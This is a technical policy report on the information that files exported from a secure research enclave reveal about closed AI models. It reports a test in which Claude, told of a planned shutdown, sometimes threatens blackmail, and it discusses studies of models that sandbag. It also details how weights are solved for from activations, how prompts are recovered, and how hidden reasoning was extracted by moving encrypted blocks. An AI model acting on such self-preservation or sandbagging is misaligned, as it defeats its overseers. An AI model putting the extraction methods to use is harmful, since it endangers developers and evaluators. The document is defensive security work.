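| Identifier of an adapter kept inside | Under 100 bytes | Run the same adapter, if they get access | Depends on the developer keeping it |
| Training data and recipe | Usually kilobytes to a few megabytes | Repeat the training on this or another model | The data may be dangerous |
| Evaluation scores | A few bytes each | Compare results | Readers have to trust the team |
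| The adapter itself | 10 to 200 MB | Study its numbers, or run it with the base | Reviewers can't read it |

Keeping the adapter inside the enclave preserves the most evidence. The enclave stores it under an identifier that the team can cite in its paper, and later researchers can ask to run it. An adapter fits only the exact base model it was trained on, so the developer also has to keep that version. The access agreement should specify for how long.

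People outside the enclave can use a training recipe to try the method on an open model, although this doesn't confirm the finding about the closed one. The recipe should include the training examples, rank, learning rate and random seed, because the same data can produce somewhat different adapters. Charnock and colleagues warn that leaked custom training sets and methods for bypassing safeguards could help people misuse models. A hundred harmful examples fit within almost any size cap, so someone has to read the training examples before they leave the enclave.

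Exporting only scores reveals the least information but also provides the weakest evidence. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing summarised or redacted audit findings while boards, executives and sometimes regulators receive the full report. A developer could similarly publish an adapter's scores and let a regulator's experts run the adapter inside the enclave. The sandbagging team, whose training data might be one harmless worked example, should export the recipe and leave the adapter in the enclave. If the team had trained the model to answer dangerous questions, the recipe should stay inside too.

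A reviewer who has to approve the adapter itself can't tell what it does by reading its 42 million numbers. *Adapters as Data* (2026) notes that an adapter's behaviour is hard to predict before someone runs it. Running it shows what it does on the chosen prompts, but the file could still contain something else. The developer can check further by repeating the training from the recipe and by testing whether *BA* overlaps with the strongest components of *W*. Checking the file's general structure isn't enough, because Ahn and colleagues designed adapters that contain part of the base model to look like ordinary ones.

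The reviewer can also reduce the space for hidden data. Infinitely many pairs of *B* and *A* have the same product (doubling *B* and halving *A*, for example, leaves it unchanged), so a dishonest researcher could hide information unrelated to the adapter's behaviour in the choice of pair. Han and colleagues show how to convert all equivalent pairs to one standard form, which takes little computation and doesn't change what the adapter does. If the team only wants to report how strongly training changed each layer, it can export the 16 singular values of each *BA* instead of the adapter. For 160 matrices, that is 2,560 numbers, or about 5 kB.

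## Activations, probes and other interpretability results

The sandbagging team trained its probe on a table of activations, and may want to export that table too so that colleagues can train better probes on it. Activations can reveal weights, because a weight matrix turns one set of activations into another, and someone who has both sets can solve for the matrix.

Brundage and colleagues put full activations in the same category as weights, as does the RUSI matrix. Export rules need finer distinctions, because what researchers derive from activations ranges from a working imitation of a layer to a single percentage.

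### Solving for a weight matrix

Take a layer that computes *y* = *Wx*. Write its inputs for several tokens as the columns of a matrix *X* and its outputs as the columns of *Y*. Then *Y* = *WX*, and with enough independent inputs

*W* = *YX*⁺

where *X*⁺ is the pseudoinverse of *X*. With exactly as many independent tokens as the input has numbers, this is the ordinary inverse. With more tokens, the formula gives the matrix that fits all the pairs with the smallest total squared error, a method known as least squares.

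Suppose *W* has the rows (1, 2) and (3, −1). The input (1, 1) gives the output (3, 2), and the input (2, 1) gives (4, 5). The inputs differ by (1, 0), so the difference between the outputs, (1, 3), is the first column of *W*. Subtracting that column from the first output leaves the second column, (2, −1), so these two input-output pairs are enough to recover all four weights.

*SEEK* (2022) uses the same equations in an attack on a system for running models privately. Recovering the weights is even easier for an attacker who can choose the inputs. An input of zeros reveals the constant that the layer adds, and an input with one non-zero entry reveals a column of *W*.

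At a hidden dimension of 8,192, about 8,192 independent tokens, or roughly 6,000 words of text, are enough to recover a weight matrix *W*. At 16 bits per number, each of the two activation matrices takes up 134 MB, so the export is 268 MB, twice the size of *W* itself. A cap designed to stop weight theft therefore also limits this method. The strict project budget of 25 MB has room for about 760 pairs of activations, which show how *W* acts on 760 of its 8,192 directions. The method becomes dangerous if "research data" is exempt from the cap.

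Two exports that look safe separately can also reveal weights when combined. In attention, a layer multiplies its normalised activations by a weight matrix to get vectors called values, which the software caches. If one team exports a layer's activations and another exports the cached values for the same prompts, anyone with both files can solve for that matrix.

Final-layer activations and logits form such a pair too, and having both resolves the ambiguity that Carlini and colleagues proved outputs alone can't resolve. Activations recorded before the first layer reveal weights without being paired with anything, because in most current models they are the stored vectors for the tokens, which are themselves weights.

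### When a nonlinear step lies in between

Researchers usually record activations between whole layers, and no single matrix maps one set to the next. A typical feed-forward block multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix, so least squares can find only the best linear approximation of the block.

Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, measured how well a linear map can imitate a feed-forward block. He ran text through three small open models, recorded 15,000 to 30,000 input-output pairs per block and fitted a linear map to them. In GPT-2, the map explained 99.6% of the variation in one block's outputs but only 22% in another's. Neither a block's depth nor its type of nonlinear function predicted how well the map would fit.

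He then put the fitted maps into the running models and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. Replacing the same early block raised perplexity by 1.1 in GPT-2 but by 63 in Pythia-160m, which has the same width and depth.

The imitations also don't combine into a working model. In *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026), replacing the last block of Mistral 7B with a linear map raised perplexity by only 1.71, while replacing five blocks in sequence raised it by 151. Each imitation passes its errors to the next, which then receives inputs unlike those used to fit it.

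These are compression studies, so they show how well a simple fit works, and a determined attacker could fit something more flexible. An export from inside the block removes the difficulty, because the nonlinear function is usually a standard one such as GELU. The numbers just before it are the output of the first matrix, and applying the function to them gives the input of the second. An attacker can then fit each matrix by ordinary least squares, although the second needs more tokens because its input is wider.

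### Noise and secret rotations

Noise distorts the attacker's estimate of *W* most when the recorded inputs are similar. In the two-by-two example, the inputs (1, 1) and (1.01, 1) give the outputs (3, 2) and (3.01, 2.03). If the team rounds the outputs to one decimal place, both become (3.0, 2.0), and the attacker wrongly concludes that the first column of *W* is zero.

Real activations are close to this case because they vary a lot in a few directions and hardly at all in others. The condition number measures how unevenly they vary, and so how much errors can grow. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) reports typical condition numbers of 10 million to 100 million for transformers. Collecting more tokens averages out errors in the outputs, but not the bias caused by errors in the inputs.

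The weak directions can matter a lot. *Variance Is Not Importance* reports that keeping only the eight strongest of 768 directions, which held 95% of the variation, raised perplexity from 47 to 3,441. Noise that hides the weak directions could therefore spoil a stolen copy, but it would also spoil honest research on them.

Developers who test this protection themselves can badly underestimate the leak if they fit the linear map poorly. On an early block of GPT-2, Whipp found that a map trained gradually for 3,000 steps explained about 25% of the variation, while one computed with the exact formula explained 95%.

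A secret rotation preserves more of the research. The developer multiplies every exported activation by the same secret matrix, which changes the coordinates but keeps all lengths and angles. Linear probes and clustering work as well as before, but researchers can no longer study individual coordinates. In the example, if the rotation turns (1, 0) into (0.6, −0.8) and (0, 1) into (0.8, 0.6), the attacker recovers the rows (3, 0.4) and (1, −2.2) instead of the real ones.

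A rotation hides the original numbers but may not hide the function they compute. If the developer uses one rotation throughout, the recovered matrices still fit together and could form a model that works in the rotated coordinates. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) reports that such changes of coordinates left GPT-2's loss practically unchanged, at 3.27 compared with 3.28. Using a new rotation for every export prevents the matrices from fitting together, unless the exports share enough tokens for an attacker to align them.

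The rotation also has to be unrestricted. *When Shuffling Fails* (2026) describes an attack on a system that rotated known pairs of coordinates separately, and notes that a single known vector would not determine an unrestricted rotation. Determining one would take about 8,192 independent known vectors. Outsiders have no such vectors for a closed model, but they would if it were a lightly modified public one. Shuffling the coordinates is weaker than an unrestricted rotation because it leaves each vector's average unchanged. *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation (Technical Report)* (2026) explains how attackers can use this kind of average to match scrambled vectors to known ones.

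### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

An activation vector usually represents many concepts at once. To separate them, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, which turns the vector into a much longer list of feature values, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector from that list:

*f* = max(*Ex* + *b*, 0)

*x̂* = *Df* + *c*

The exported file contains the encoder matrix *E*, the decoder matrix *D* and the offsets *b* and *c*. Each column of *D* is a direction in the model's activations that researchers can often label with a concept. The encoder and decoder are trained only to reproduce the activations they are given, so the file describes which activations occur in the model but not what the next layer does with them.

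A transcoder can have exactly the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but researchers train its output to match a layer's *output*, so it learns to approximate the layer's computation. For the two-by-two layer and the input (1, 1), a good sparse autoencoder returns about (1, 1), and a good transcoder returns about (3, 2).

A transcoder is more dangerous than a fixed set of paired activations because its owner can feed it any number of new inputs and collect new pairs. These pairs are only as accurate as the transcoder, and they become unreliable for inputs unlike its training data. In a standard transformer, feed-forward blocks hold about two thirds of each layer's weights, so a transcoder for every block would imitate a large part of the model. The attention weights would still be missing, and errors would build up from block to block, though presumably more slowly than with linear maps.

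Biswas and colleagues point out that a collection of accurately recovered weight directions doesn't necessarily produce a useful classifier. Their experiments didn't start from exported sparse autoencoders or transcoders, so they provide little evidence about how close someone could get to a good model with those files.

Both kinds of file are large. With 65,536 features and a hidden dimension of 8,192, *E* and *D* together contain about 1.07 billion numbers, or 2.1 GB at 16 bits. That is about twice the size of the feed-forward block a transcoder would imitate, and 86 times the strict project budget. A team can still export selected features, at about 33 kB each for the encoder and decoder directions. Exporting one transcoder feature releases only a small fragment of a layer, far less than exporting the whole file.

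### Graphs, steering vectors and probes

An attribution graph shows which features influenced which others while the model answered one prompt. It contains feature labels, connections and a strength for each connection, which software often calculates from gradients. A graph with 1,000 connections can fit in about 8 kB. Without the dictionary that defines the features, a reader knows a feature only by its label and examples, and can't calculate what the model would do with a different prompt. Someone with thousands of graphs could still map how a closed model handles a subject, and the labels may disclose confidential information.

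A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) describes making a vector for a concept by asking the model to "Tell me about" it, recording the activation just before the answer, and subtracting the average over 100 other concepts. The vector has one number per hidden dimension, or 16 kB at a width of 8,192. It discloses the hidden dimension and one direction, and steering the model with it requires access to the model's activations.

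A simple probe is the same size as the activation vector it reads. Its coefficients depend on both the model and the examples the team labelled as deceptive or honest, so an outsider can infer very little from them about any particular weight. Exporting 1,000 probes would reveal 1,000 directions in the model's activation space, which is far from enough to reproduce how a layer turns inputs into outputs.

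This holds only if the vectors are what the team says they are. A malicious researcher could label rows of a weight matrix as probes, and about 1,500 rows would fit into 25 MB. Some correctly labelled vectors are also close to weights. Gurnee and colleagues calculate one vector per token at each layer, and at the final layer those vectors are the rows of the last weight matrix, up to a common scale. A reviewer therefore needs to know how the team made each vector and at which layer.

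The table lists the exports roughly in order of how much of the model each one reveals. The order is a judgement based on the contents of each file.

| Export | Size at width 8,192 | What it gives an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Activations from both sides of a linear map, 8,192 tokens | 268 MB | The weight matrix, nearly exactly if noise is low |
| Transcoder with 65,536 features | 2.1 GB | A working imitation of one block |
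| Activations from one layer, 8,192 tokens | 134 MB | Hidden dimension, material for imitation, possibly the prompts |
| Sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features | 2.1 GB | Hidden dimension and a catalogue of directions |
| Attribution graph with 1,000 connections | About 8 kB | Part of the model's processing of one prompt |
| Steering vector | 16 kB | Hidden dimension and one direction |
| Probe | 16 kB | Hidden dimension and one direction |
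| Accuracy figure | A few bytes | How well the probe worked |

A single layer's activations rank below a transcoder because they don't provide equations for the weights on their own. But they do provide 8,192 target numbers per token for training an imitation model, whereas a transcript provides only the token itself. It is uncertain how much this would help someone copy a large closed model.

### What Anthropic shows of its closed models

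Anthropic publishes interpretability research on models whose weights it keeps secret, so its choices are some evidence of what a developer considers safe to show. In 2025 it published attribution graphs. The July 2026 paper by Gurnee and colleagues examines the internals of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in more depth and checks key results on other Claude models.

Its method, the Jacobian lens, calculates how a small change in an activation would affect the model's current or later output. For each layer, the researchers average this effect over 1,000 prompts and store it in a matrix with one row and one column per activation dimension. Multiplying an activation by this matrix and then by the model's last layer gives every token a score. The paper lists the highest-scoring tokens as words.

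These lists can be important evidence. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a test in which Claude learns that an executive plans to shut it down and has a secret that could be used for blackmail. The words "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lists before Claude had written anything. Claude sometimes threatened blackmail in this test when the researchers switched off the patterns associated with such words, but never otherwise.

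Anthropic released the code for the method and the prompts from the experiments. Anthropic and Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' internals, also set up a demonstration on open-weight models. The announced release doesn't include the lens matrices for Claude, or the sparse autoencoders and transcoders trained for several experiments. The paper reports results for 25 evenly spaced layers, numbered from 0 to 100. The stated purpose of this scale is to let readers interpret the numbers as percentages, but it also avoids disclosing how many layers Claude has.

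Exporting words instead of vectors saves a lot of space. For a prompt of 100 tokens, ten words for each token at each of 25 layers take up about 53 kB, assuming a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. The corresponding activations, at a width of 8,192, would take up 41 MB. A reviewer can also read the words, whereas nobody can read a file of activations.

Anthropic's omissions are weaker evidence than the material it published, because it may have withheld the lens matrices either for security or because few outsiders could use them without Claude's activations. Anyone can download an open-weight model and calculate the matrices or train a transcoder, so publishing those files saves other researchers work and reveals nothing about the model that the weights don't already. The common practice of sharing dictionaries for open models therefore doesn't show that sharing them for a closed model is safe.

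Readers can test the lens on an open model but can't check the word lists for Claude. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes an interface that would give outside evaluators signals from a closed model's internals without the raw weights, and would limit what they could export. The interface still needs to be built and tested. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* that the underlying measurements are feasible, based on recording activations of the 744-billion-weight model GLM-5.1 in an enclave.

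### Recovering the prompt from its activations

Activations can also reveal the text that produced them, even if that text has been removed from the exported file. The text may be an evaluator's private test or a developer's hidden instructions.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) that, under standard assumptions, two different prompts almost never give a transformer exactly the same final activation. They also built a method, SIPIT, that recovers the prompt from the activations of all its tokens at one layer. Starting with the first token, SIPIT runs candidates from the vocabulary through the model until the activation matches, then keeps that token and repeats the search for the next one. This works because each activation depends only on the current token and those before it. SIPIT uses gradients to try the most likely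 candidates first.

On GPT-2 Small, SIPIT recovered all 100 of the 20-token test prompts exactly, taking an average of 28 seconds each. Ten of them were random strings of tokens, so the method doesn't depend on guessing plausible text. It also recovered every token of 50 ten-token prompts from a version of Llama-3.1-8B with weights compressed to 4 bits, taking about nine minutes per prompt. At that pace, a 500-token test question would take roughly eight hours.

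SIPIT has to run the model, so an outsider with a file of activations from a closed model can't use it. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes another method with the same limitation. But the developer has the weights, so if an evaluator sends activations from a private test set through the airlock, the developer's staff can reconstruct the questions and could train the next model on them. A researcher inside the enclave could use the same method to recover the developer's hidden instructions. If the weights leak or the developer releases them, anyone with stored activations can also reconstruct the input text.

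Someone without the weights could train a second model to turn activations back into text, but would need many examples from the model that produced them. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) used 2.68 million pairs of prompts and activations to reconstruct the meaning of a prompt from a single activation vector. The researchers could produce those pairs because the weights of their target, LLaMA 3.2 1B, are public. For a model with a width of 8,192, that many vectors alone would take up 44 GB, far more than any reasonable export limit for a project. A malicious team could avoid that limit by training the second model inside the enclave and exporting only the reconstructed text.

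The obvious ways to make such a file safer help only partly. Using a deeper layer isn't enough. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025) reports recovering prompts of up to 4,112 tokens from internal states. Its attack still recovered much of the meaning even with enough noise to degrade the model's own answers. Leaving out the prompt's activations may not be enough either. *PRISM* (2026) studies how to list a prompt's instructions using only activations recorded while the model wrote its answer.

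Exporting a single vector per prompt stops SIPIT, which needs the activations of every token. Nikolaou and colleagues say that exact recovery from the last vector alone is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method to future work. A single vector may still reveal the prompt's meaning, as the side-channel attack shows, so averages over many prompts are safer. The sandbagging team usually needs only the probe's score on each test question, so it can export the scores labeled by question number and keep the questions and their activations inside the enclave.

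## Copying capabilities from text outputs, and query budgets against it

A team that keeps its activations in the enclave and exports only transcripts is still exporting data that can be used to train another model. Complete, unedited transcripts are the best evidence for an outside reader, but they are also the best material for distillation.

### How distillation works

Someone who wants to copy a skill, such as finding bugs in software, first collects prompts that call for it. The closed model, known as the teacher, answers them. The copier stores the answers, along with the reasoning behind them if the service shows it, and may discard any that fail an automatic check, such as code that crashes. The copier then fine-tunes a second model, the student, to give a higher probability to every token the teacher wrote. For a prompt *x* and an answer with tokens *y*₁ to *yₙ*, training lowers

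loss = −(1/*n*) Σₜ log *q*(*yₜ* | *x*, *y*₁, …, *yₜ*₋₁)

where *q* is the student's probability. If the student gave one of the teacher's tokens a probability of 0.1, that token adds 2.3 to the sum. Once training has raised the probability to 0.5, it adds 0.7.

The formula uses only the teacher's words. The transcripts therefore remain as useful for training if a developer rounds the teacher's log-probabilities, adds noise to them or withholds them, or hides its activations and gradients. The student can also differ from the teacher in size and architecture.

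A teacher model can also supply grades. Anthropic alleges that one company used Anthropic's model Claude to grade answers against a rubric, so that the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, where a model tries answers and learns from their scores. A table of the closed model's grades for other texts is therefore useful training data, unlike a table of its own test results, which is of little use for training.

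Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that some, including OpenAI, also sell tools for distillation. Developers object to distillation done without their permission.

### The campaigns alleged in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic alleged in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that three Chinese companies had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts: more than 150,000 exchanges by DeepSeek, more than 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and more than 13 million by MiniMax. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. By Anthropic's account, the companies used resellers, and one reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within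 24 hours.

OpenAI reported a smaller campaign in July to extract the reasoning its models hide from users. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 extraction requests over two days. OpenAI said people associated with Moonshot were at the core of the campaign, but it wasn't sure that a single actor was behind all of it. It also said the attempts had not necessarily succeeded.

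That September, the NSA, CISA and FBI also accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models through millions of requests since at least late 2024. Their joint 2026 publication, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, said this had happened "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that this hedged claim about awareness is weaker than a claim that the government directed the campaigns.

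China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless and said AI companies everywhere, including American ones, use distillation. The Foreign Ministry said China's progress came from its own technology. Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports both replies. Moonshot had already denied in July that it made its Kimi K3 model by distillation. None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment.

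The ministry has a point about common practice. Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, written by a developer of the open Olmo models, describes distillation from closed services as a long-standing grey area. Olmo was trained partly on the outputs of closed models, and the trial between Elon Musk and OpenAI revealed that Musk's company xAI had distilled from OpenAI's models.

Outsiders can't settle the dispute, because Anthropic and OpenAI hold the logs and compete with the companies they accuse. The published figures count requests and don't show how much any Chinese model gained from them. A request that a reseller passed on for an ordinary customer may never have been used for training.

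### How few answers are enough

Distillation can also work with far less data. In January 2025, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues ran an experiment called s1, in which they fine-tuned a public model with 32 billion weights on 1,000 worked solutions. Most of the solutions' value lay in their long reasoning, which a Google model had written. The public model's score on a competition maths exam roughly doubled.

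This is less alarming for anyone setting a cap than it sounds, because the 1,000 examples probably taught the student little mathematics. The researchers suggested that it had already learned the skill in its original training and only had to learn to use it. A single worked example restored the sandbaggers in the same way in the contest run by Taylor and colleagues. Researchers call this elicitation, as distinct from giving the student a capability it never had.

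Sampling gives a rough way to tell the two apart. Before any training, someone can let the student attempt a hard problem many times. If it succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

A student that is right only 2% of the time has an 87% chance of solving the problem at least once in 100 attempts. If it does, the student already had the ability. A second check is to train one copy of the student on the closed model's answers and another on correct answers the student wrote itself. If both improve equally, training on the closed model's answers gave no benefit over training on the student's own.

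Transferring a new skill seems to take more data, though nobody has a reliable figure for how much. According to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, the student's capabilities depend partly on how many outputs the copier obtains and partly on the computing power available for training. Public collections of reasoning examples now range from about a thousand examples to about a million, which suggests that the larger collections teach something the first thousand examples don't. Transferring a fact can take much less data. If a student lacks only one step of a dangerous procedure, a single answer can supply it.

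This makes the number of answers exported from an enclave a poor measure of risk on its own. A rival that can download a million ordinary maths transcripts gains almost nothing from a thousand similar ones, but it would gain much more from a thousand in which the closed model does something no public model can do.

### What the hidden reasoning adds

Most providers now show users only a summary of a model's reasoning. OpenAI calls the full version protected reasoning, and in November 2026 it described an internal study of how much this protection achieves. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* raises the concern that a student model trained on harmless coding and defensive security work could pick up skills that are also useful for attacks.

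The researchers trained two copies of the same student model on a teacher model's work. They trained one copy on what a user normally sees, which is the final answers, summaries of the reasoning and the teacher's interactions with software tools, and the other on the teacher's exact reasoning. They then compared the two copies' performance on cybersecurity tests, so the study measured only what the exact reasoning added.

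After the first round of fine-tuning, the copy with the exact reasoning usually did better. OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* reports that after further training by reinforcement learning, this copy stayed ahead only when it could use the largest amount of computing power tested, and the other copy did better with less. OpenAI concluded that protecting the reasoning can limit how much cyber capability passes to a student. The fine-tuning result supports this conclusion well, but the reinforcement learning result supports it only in part. Neither result shows how much capability the visible answers transferred by themselves, and withholding the reasoning does not prevent that transfer.

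OpenAI also tested how easily attackers could extract the reasoning, using six attacking models that automatically adapted their prompts. Attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with new ones. For reasoning from the current request, the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. These results are OpenAI's own, and because they compare two different models, they don't isolate the effect of any one safeguard. They also measure whether attackers obtained the text, not whether a student model trained on it would have improved.

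The older weakness involved the encrypted block in which OpenAI's service gives the user the model's reasoning. The user's software sends this block back with the next request. In some of the July attempts, operators moved a block into another conversation and asked the model there to write out the reasoning. Independent researchers had found a related problem at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, where a weaker model would transcribe a stronger one's encrypted reasoning. GPT-6.2 ties each block to the conversation that produced it, and older models can no longer read these blocks.

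None of this protects an enclave whose researchers may read the raw reasoning, as Charnock and colleagues propose even for level AL1. The developer can still control what leaves, for example by letting the team export full answers but only the passages of reasoning its finding depends on. If the sandbagging team needs only the 50 tokens in which the model speculates about being tested, the other 1,950 tokens of a 2,000-token transcript can stay inside. But readers then lose the context of the remark, which makes it much harder to judge whether the model meant it.

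Exporting summaries of the reasoning is less satisfactory, because a summary can easily leave out the one remark that mattered and may reveal more than it appears to. A research outline from the University of Oxford proposes testing whether someone can reconstruct the full reasoning from partial summaries.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a trait through data unrelated to that trait. They called this subliminal learning. They gave a teacher model a preference for owls and had it generate data that never mentioned owls, such as lists of numbers. A student model trained on that data acquired the same preference, provided that it started from the same base model as the teacher. According to the Oxford outline, this works with tokens alone, without logits.

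A toy model with two weights shows how it can happen. Each question is described by two numbers, one for each weight. The model multiplies each number by its weight and adds the results to get an answer. The question about owls is (0, 1) and an unrelated question about numbers is (1, 1). The base model has weights (0, 0), so it answers 0 to both. Its developer then makes a teacher with weights (0, 1), which answers 1 to both.

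Suppose a student starts from the same base and learns only to match the teacher on the question about numbers. Gradient training changes both weights equally and ends at (0.5, 0.5). The student gives the right answer about numbers, 1, but its answer about owls has risen from 0 to 0.5. A student that started from a different base, with weights (2, 0), would end at (1.5, −0.5). Its answer about owls would fall from 0 to −0.5, away from the teacher's.

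The same argument works for large models as long as the changes are small. Let *Δ* be the difference between the teacher's weights and the shared starting weights, and let *J* be the matrix of how much each output changes with each weight. One small training step of size *η* towards the teacher's outputs changes the student's weights by *ηJ*ᵀ*JΔ*. The dot product of this change with *Δ* is *η*|*JΔ*|², which can't be negative. So imitating the teacher on any data moves the student towards the teacher's weights, or at least not away from them.

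A filter that removes dangerous words stops readers from learning a dangerous procedure directly, so it is worth having, but it can't catch a trait that no word expresses. Passing the filter therefore doesn't make a file safe to train on. Outsiders seldom have the base of a closed model, which limits the danger to a few cases, such as a closed model built on a public base or a developer training on its own exported files. For example, if the sandbagging team fine-tunes a model to misbehave and exports a file of its harmless-looking answers, a developer that trains its next product on that file could pass on the misbehaviour. The simplest precaution is to record which version of the model produced each exported text, so nobody has to guess from the content.

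### Working out a query budget

If a developer lets each project export the answers to 10,000 prompts, at 2,000 tokens each, a project can export 20 million tokens. The table compares this budget with s1 and with Anthropic's allegations, assuming the same length for every answer. Anthropic reported exchanges rather than tokens, so the token counts are only illustrative.

| Source of answers | Answers | Tokens at 2,000 each | Compared with one project |
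|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 1,000 | 2 million | A tenth |
| One enclave project | 10,000 | 20 million | 1 |
| DeepSeek (alleged) | Over 150,000 | Over 300 million | Over 15 times |
| Moonshot (alleged) | Over 3.4 million | Over 6.8 billion | Over 340 times |
| MiniMax (alleged) | Over 13 million | Over 26 billion | Over 1,300 times |

The budget is tiny compared with two of the alleged campaigns, but ten times the size of s1's dataset. Even with longer reasoning, at 10,000 tokens per example, 1,000 examples would use only half the project's tokens. A cap on total data wouldn't stop the export either. The transcripts take up 80 MB at about four bytes per token, and the best lossless compression tested by Rinberg and colleagues would reduce that to about 7 MB.

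So a budget of this size can prevent someone from copying the model on an industrial scale, but not from eliciting its capabilities. That seems acceptable, given how much material for elicitation is already public. As with a data cap, exports add up across projects. Fifty projects would export 500,000 answers, more than three times the number Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek.

Per-person caps matter mainly if an intruder steals an account. If a team of five splits a budget of 10,000 answers equally, one stolen login yields at most 2,000. Spread over 20 business days, the team's budget comes to 500 answers a day, so a sudden request for all 10,000 would stand out.

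Limiting the answers that leave the enclave is much better than limiting the questions researchers may ask. The sandbagging team could run 200,000 prompts inside the enclave and export a pass or fail for each, 25 kB in total, along with the full text of a few hundred transcripts. If the enclave's software picks the transcripts at random, readers can also detect careless scoring. If 1% of the scores were wrong, a sample of 200 transcripts would have an 87% chance of including at least one that was scored wrongly.

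The developer still needs some limit on queries inside the enclave, because a malicious researcher could train a student model there on the answers. Even a small adapter for a public model could hold what the student learned from far more answers than the team may export. An honest evaluation rarely requires training one model on another's answers, so the developer can require separate permission for that and set a generous limit on ordinary queries.

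### Limiting topics and spotting unusual use

Because answers differ so much in value, a developer can set a separate export limit for each topic, which might be 5,000 transcripts for general reasoning and 50 for offensive cybersecurity. But evaluators are often there to study the dangerous topics, and a team that suspects a model of hiding its cyber skills needs evidence from cybersecurity tasks. The team can export all its scores for those tasks and let a few trusted readers see the transcripts inside the enclave.

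Public AI services look for distillation in patterns of use. Anthropic lists the typical signs as huge volume in a few areas, highly repetitive prompts and a focus on whatever is most valuable for training. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the American agencies add nonstop activity and new subscriptions that immediately reach their maximum use.

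Most of these signs would also fit an honest safety evaluation. The team studying sandbagging sends thousands of nearly identical prompts about one dangerous skill, and its scripts run all night. A detector trained on public traffic would flag this activity. In an enclave, the developer knows who the researchers are and what they plan to do, so it can compare their use with that plan instead. If the same team suddenly asked for 5,000 polished coding tutorials, the developer would have reason to ask why.

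### Spoiling the answers

Some defences change the answers so that student models learn less from them. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the teacher's next-token probabilities so that its written reasoning remains useful to a reader but becomes bad training data. In an example from a talk of the same name, the teacher still solved 80% of its problems while the student's accuracy fell from 62% to about 45%. The teacher's reasoning looked mostly sensible, with odd intrusions such as fragments of code in a problem about pocket money. The speaker expected that people could get around the defence by filtering the text.

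Copiers who adapt to the defence get around much of it. *The Distillation Game* tested such defences on two sets of maths problems and found that adaptive students recovered substantially more capability than tests with passive students had suggested. The paper also proposes a defence that combines the teacher with a stand-in for the student when generating text. It needs much less compute and keeps the reasoning more readable. Against adaptive students, the defences that need more compute had only a small advantage over it.

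The American agencies suggest that providers quietly alter their answers to suspected distillers while informing legitimate researchers. In an enclave, informing researchers is essential because the sandbagging team is looking for models that give subtly worse answers than they could, and it could not tell a hidden defence from a misbehaving model. Even if the team knew the answers had been altered, it would be measuring the defence along with the model. Access agreements should therefore rule out altered answers during the research. The developer could instead alter copies meant for publication, but then readers would no longer see what the model wrote.

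A watermark changes the text less. One common design uses a secret key to mark half of the vocabulary as favoured at each position, then makes the model choose favoured tokens slightly more often. In 1,000 tokens of ordinary text, about 500 would be favoured by chance, with a standard deviation of about 16. If the model chooses favoured tokens 60% of the time, the count rises to about 600, more than six standard deviations above 500. Anyone with the key can recognise the text, and a student model trained on enough of it may show the same preference.

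Watermarking the model's output can help to prove that someone used the text, but it doesn't stop them, and rewriting the text weakens the watermark. An enclave already keeps a copy of everything it releases, so the developer can find verbatim copies by searching. The watermark is therefore useful only for copies that a search would miss. It also slightly distorts the model's choice of words, so a team studying those choices would need output without it.

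### Whether a ban on training would hold

The developer can also forbid researchers to train models on what they export, but the ban needs careful wording. OpenAI's definition of adversarial distillation covers unauthorised use of outputs, so it would include a researcher with valid access who trains a rival model. CNAS's definition would not, because it is limited to unauthorised access on behalf of a foreign adversary. A ban on all training would block legitimate work, since the team may want to train a small classifier to spot deceptive answers or repeat its experiment on an open model. The agreement could explicitly allow those uses and forbid training general-purpose models.

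Contracts like this have done little to restrain distillation of public models. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures won't be enough either. Raising the cost of distillation or lowering the quality of the copies is unlikely, by itself, to change the incentives to distill, so governments might need broader policy tools. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was more optimistic about technical solutions when he spoke to reporters in July, according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026).

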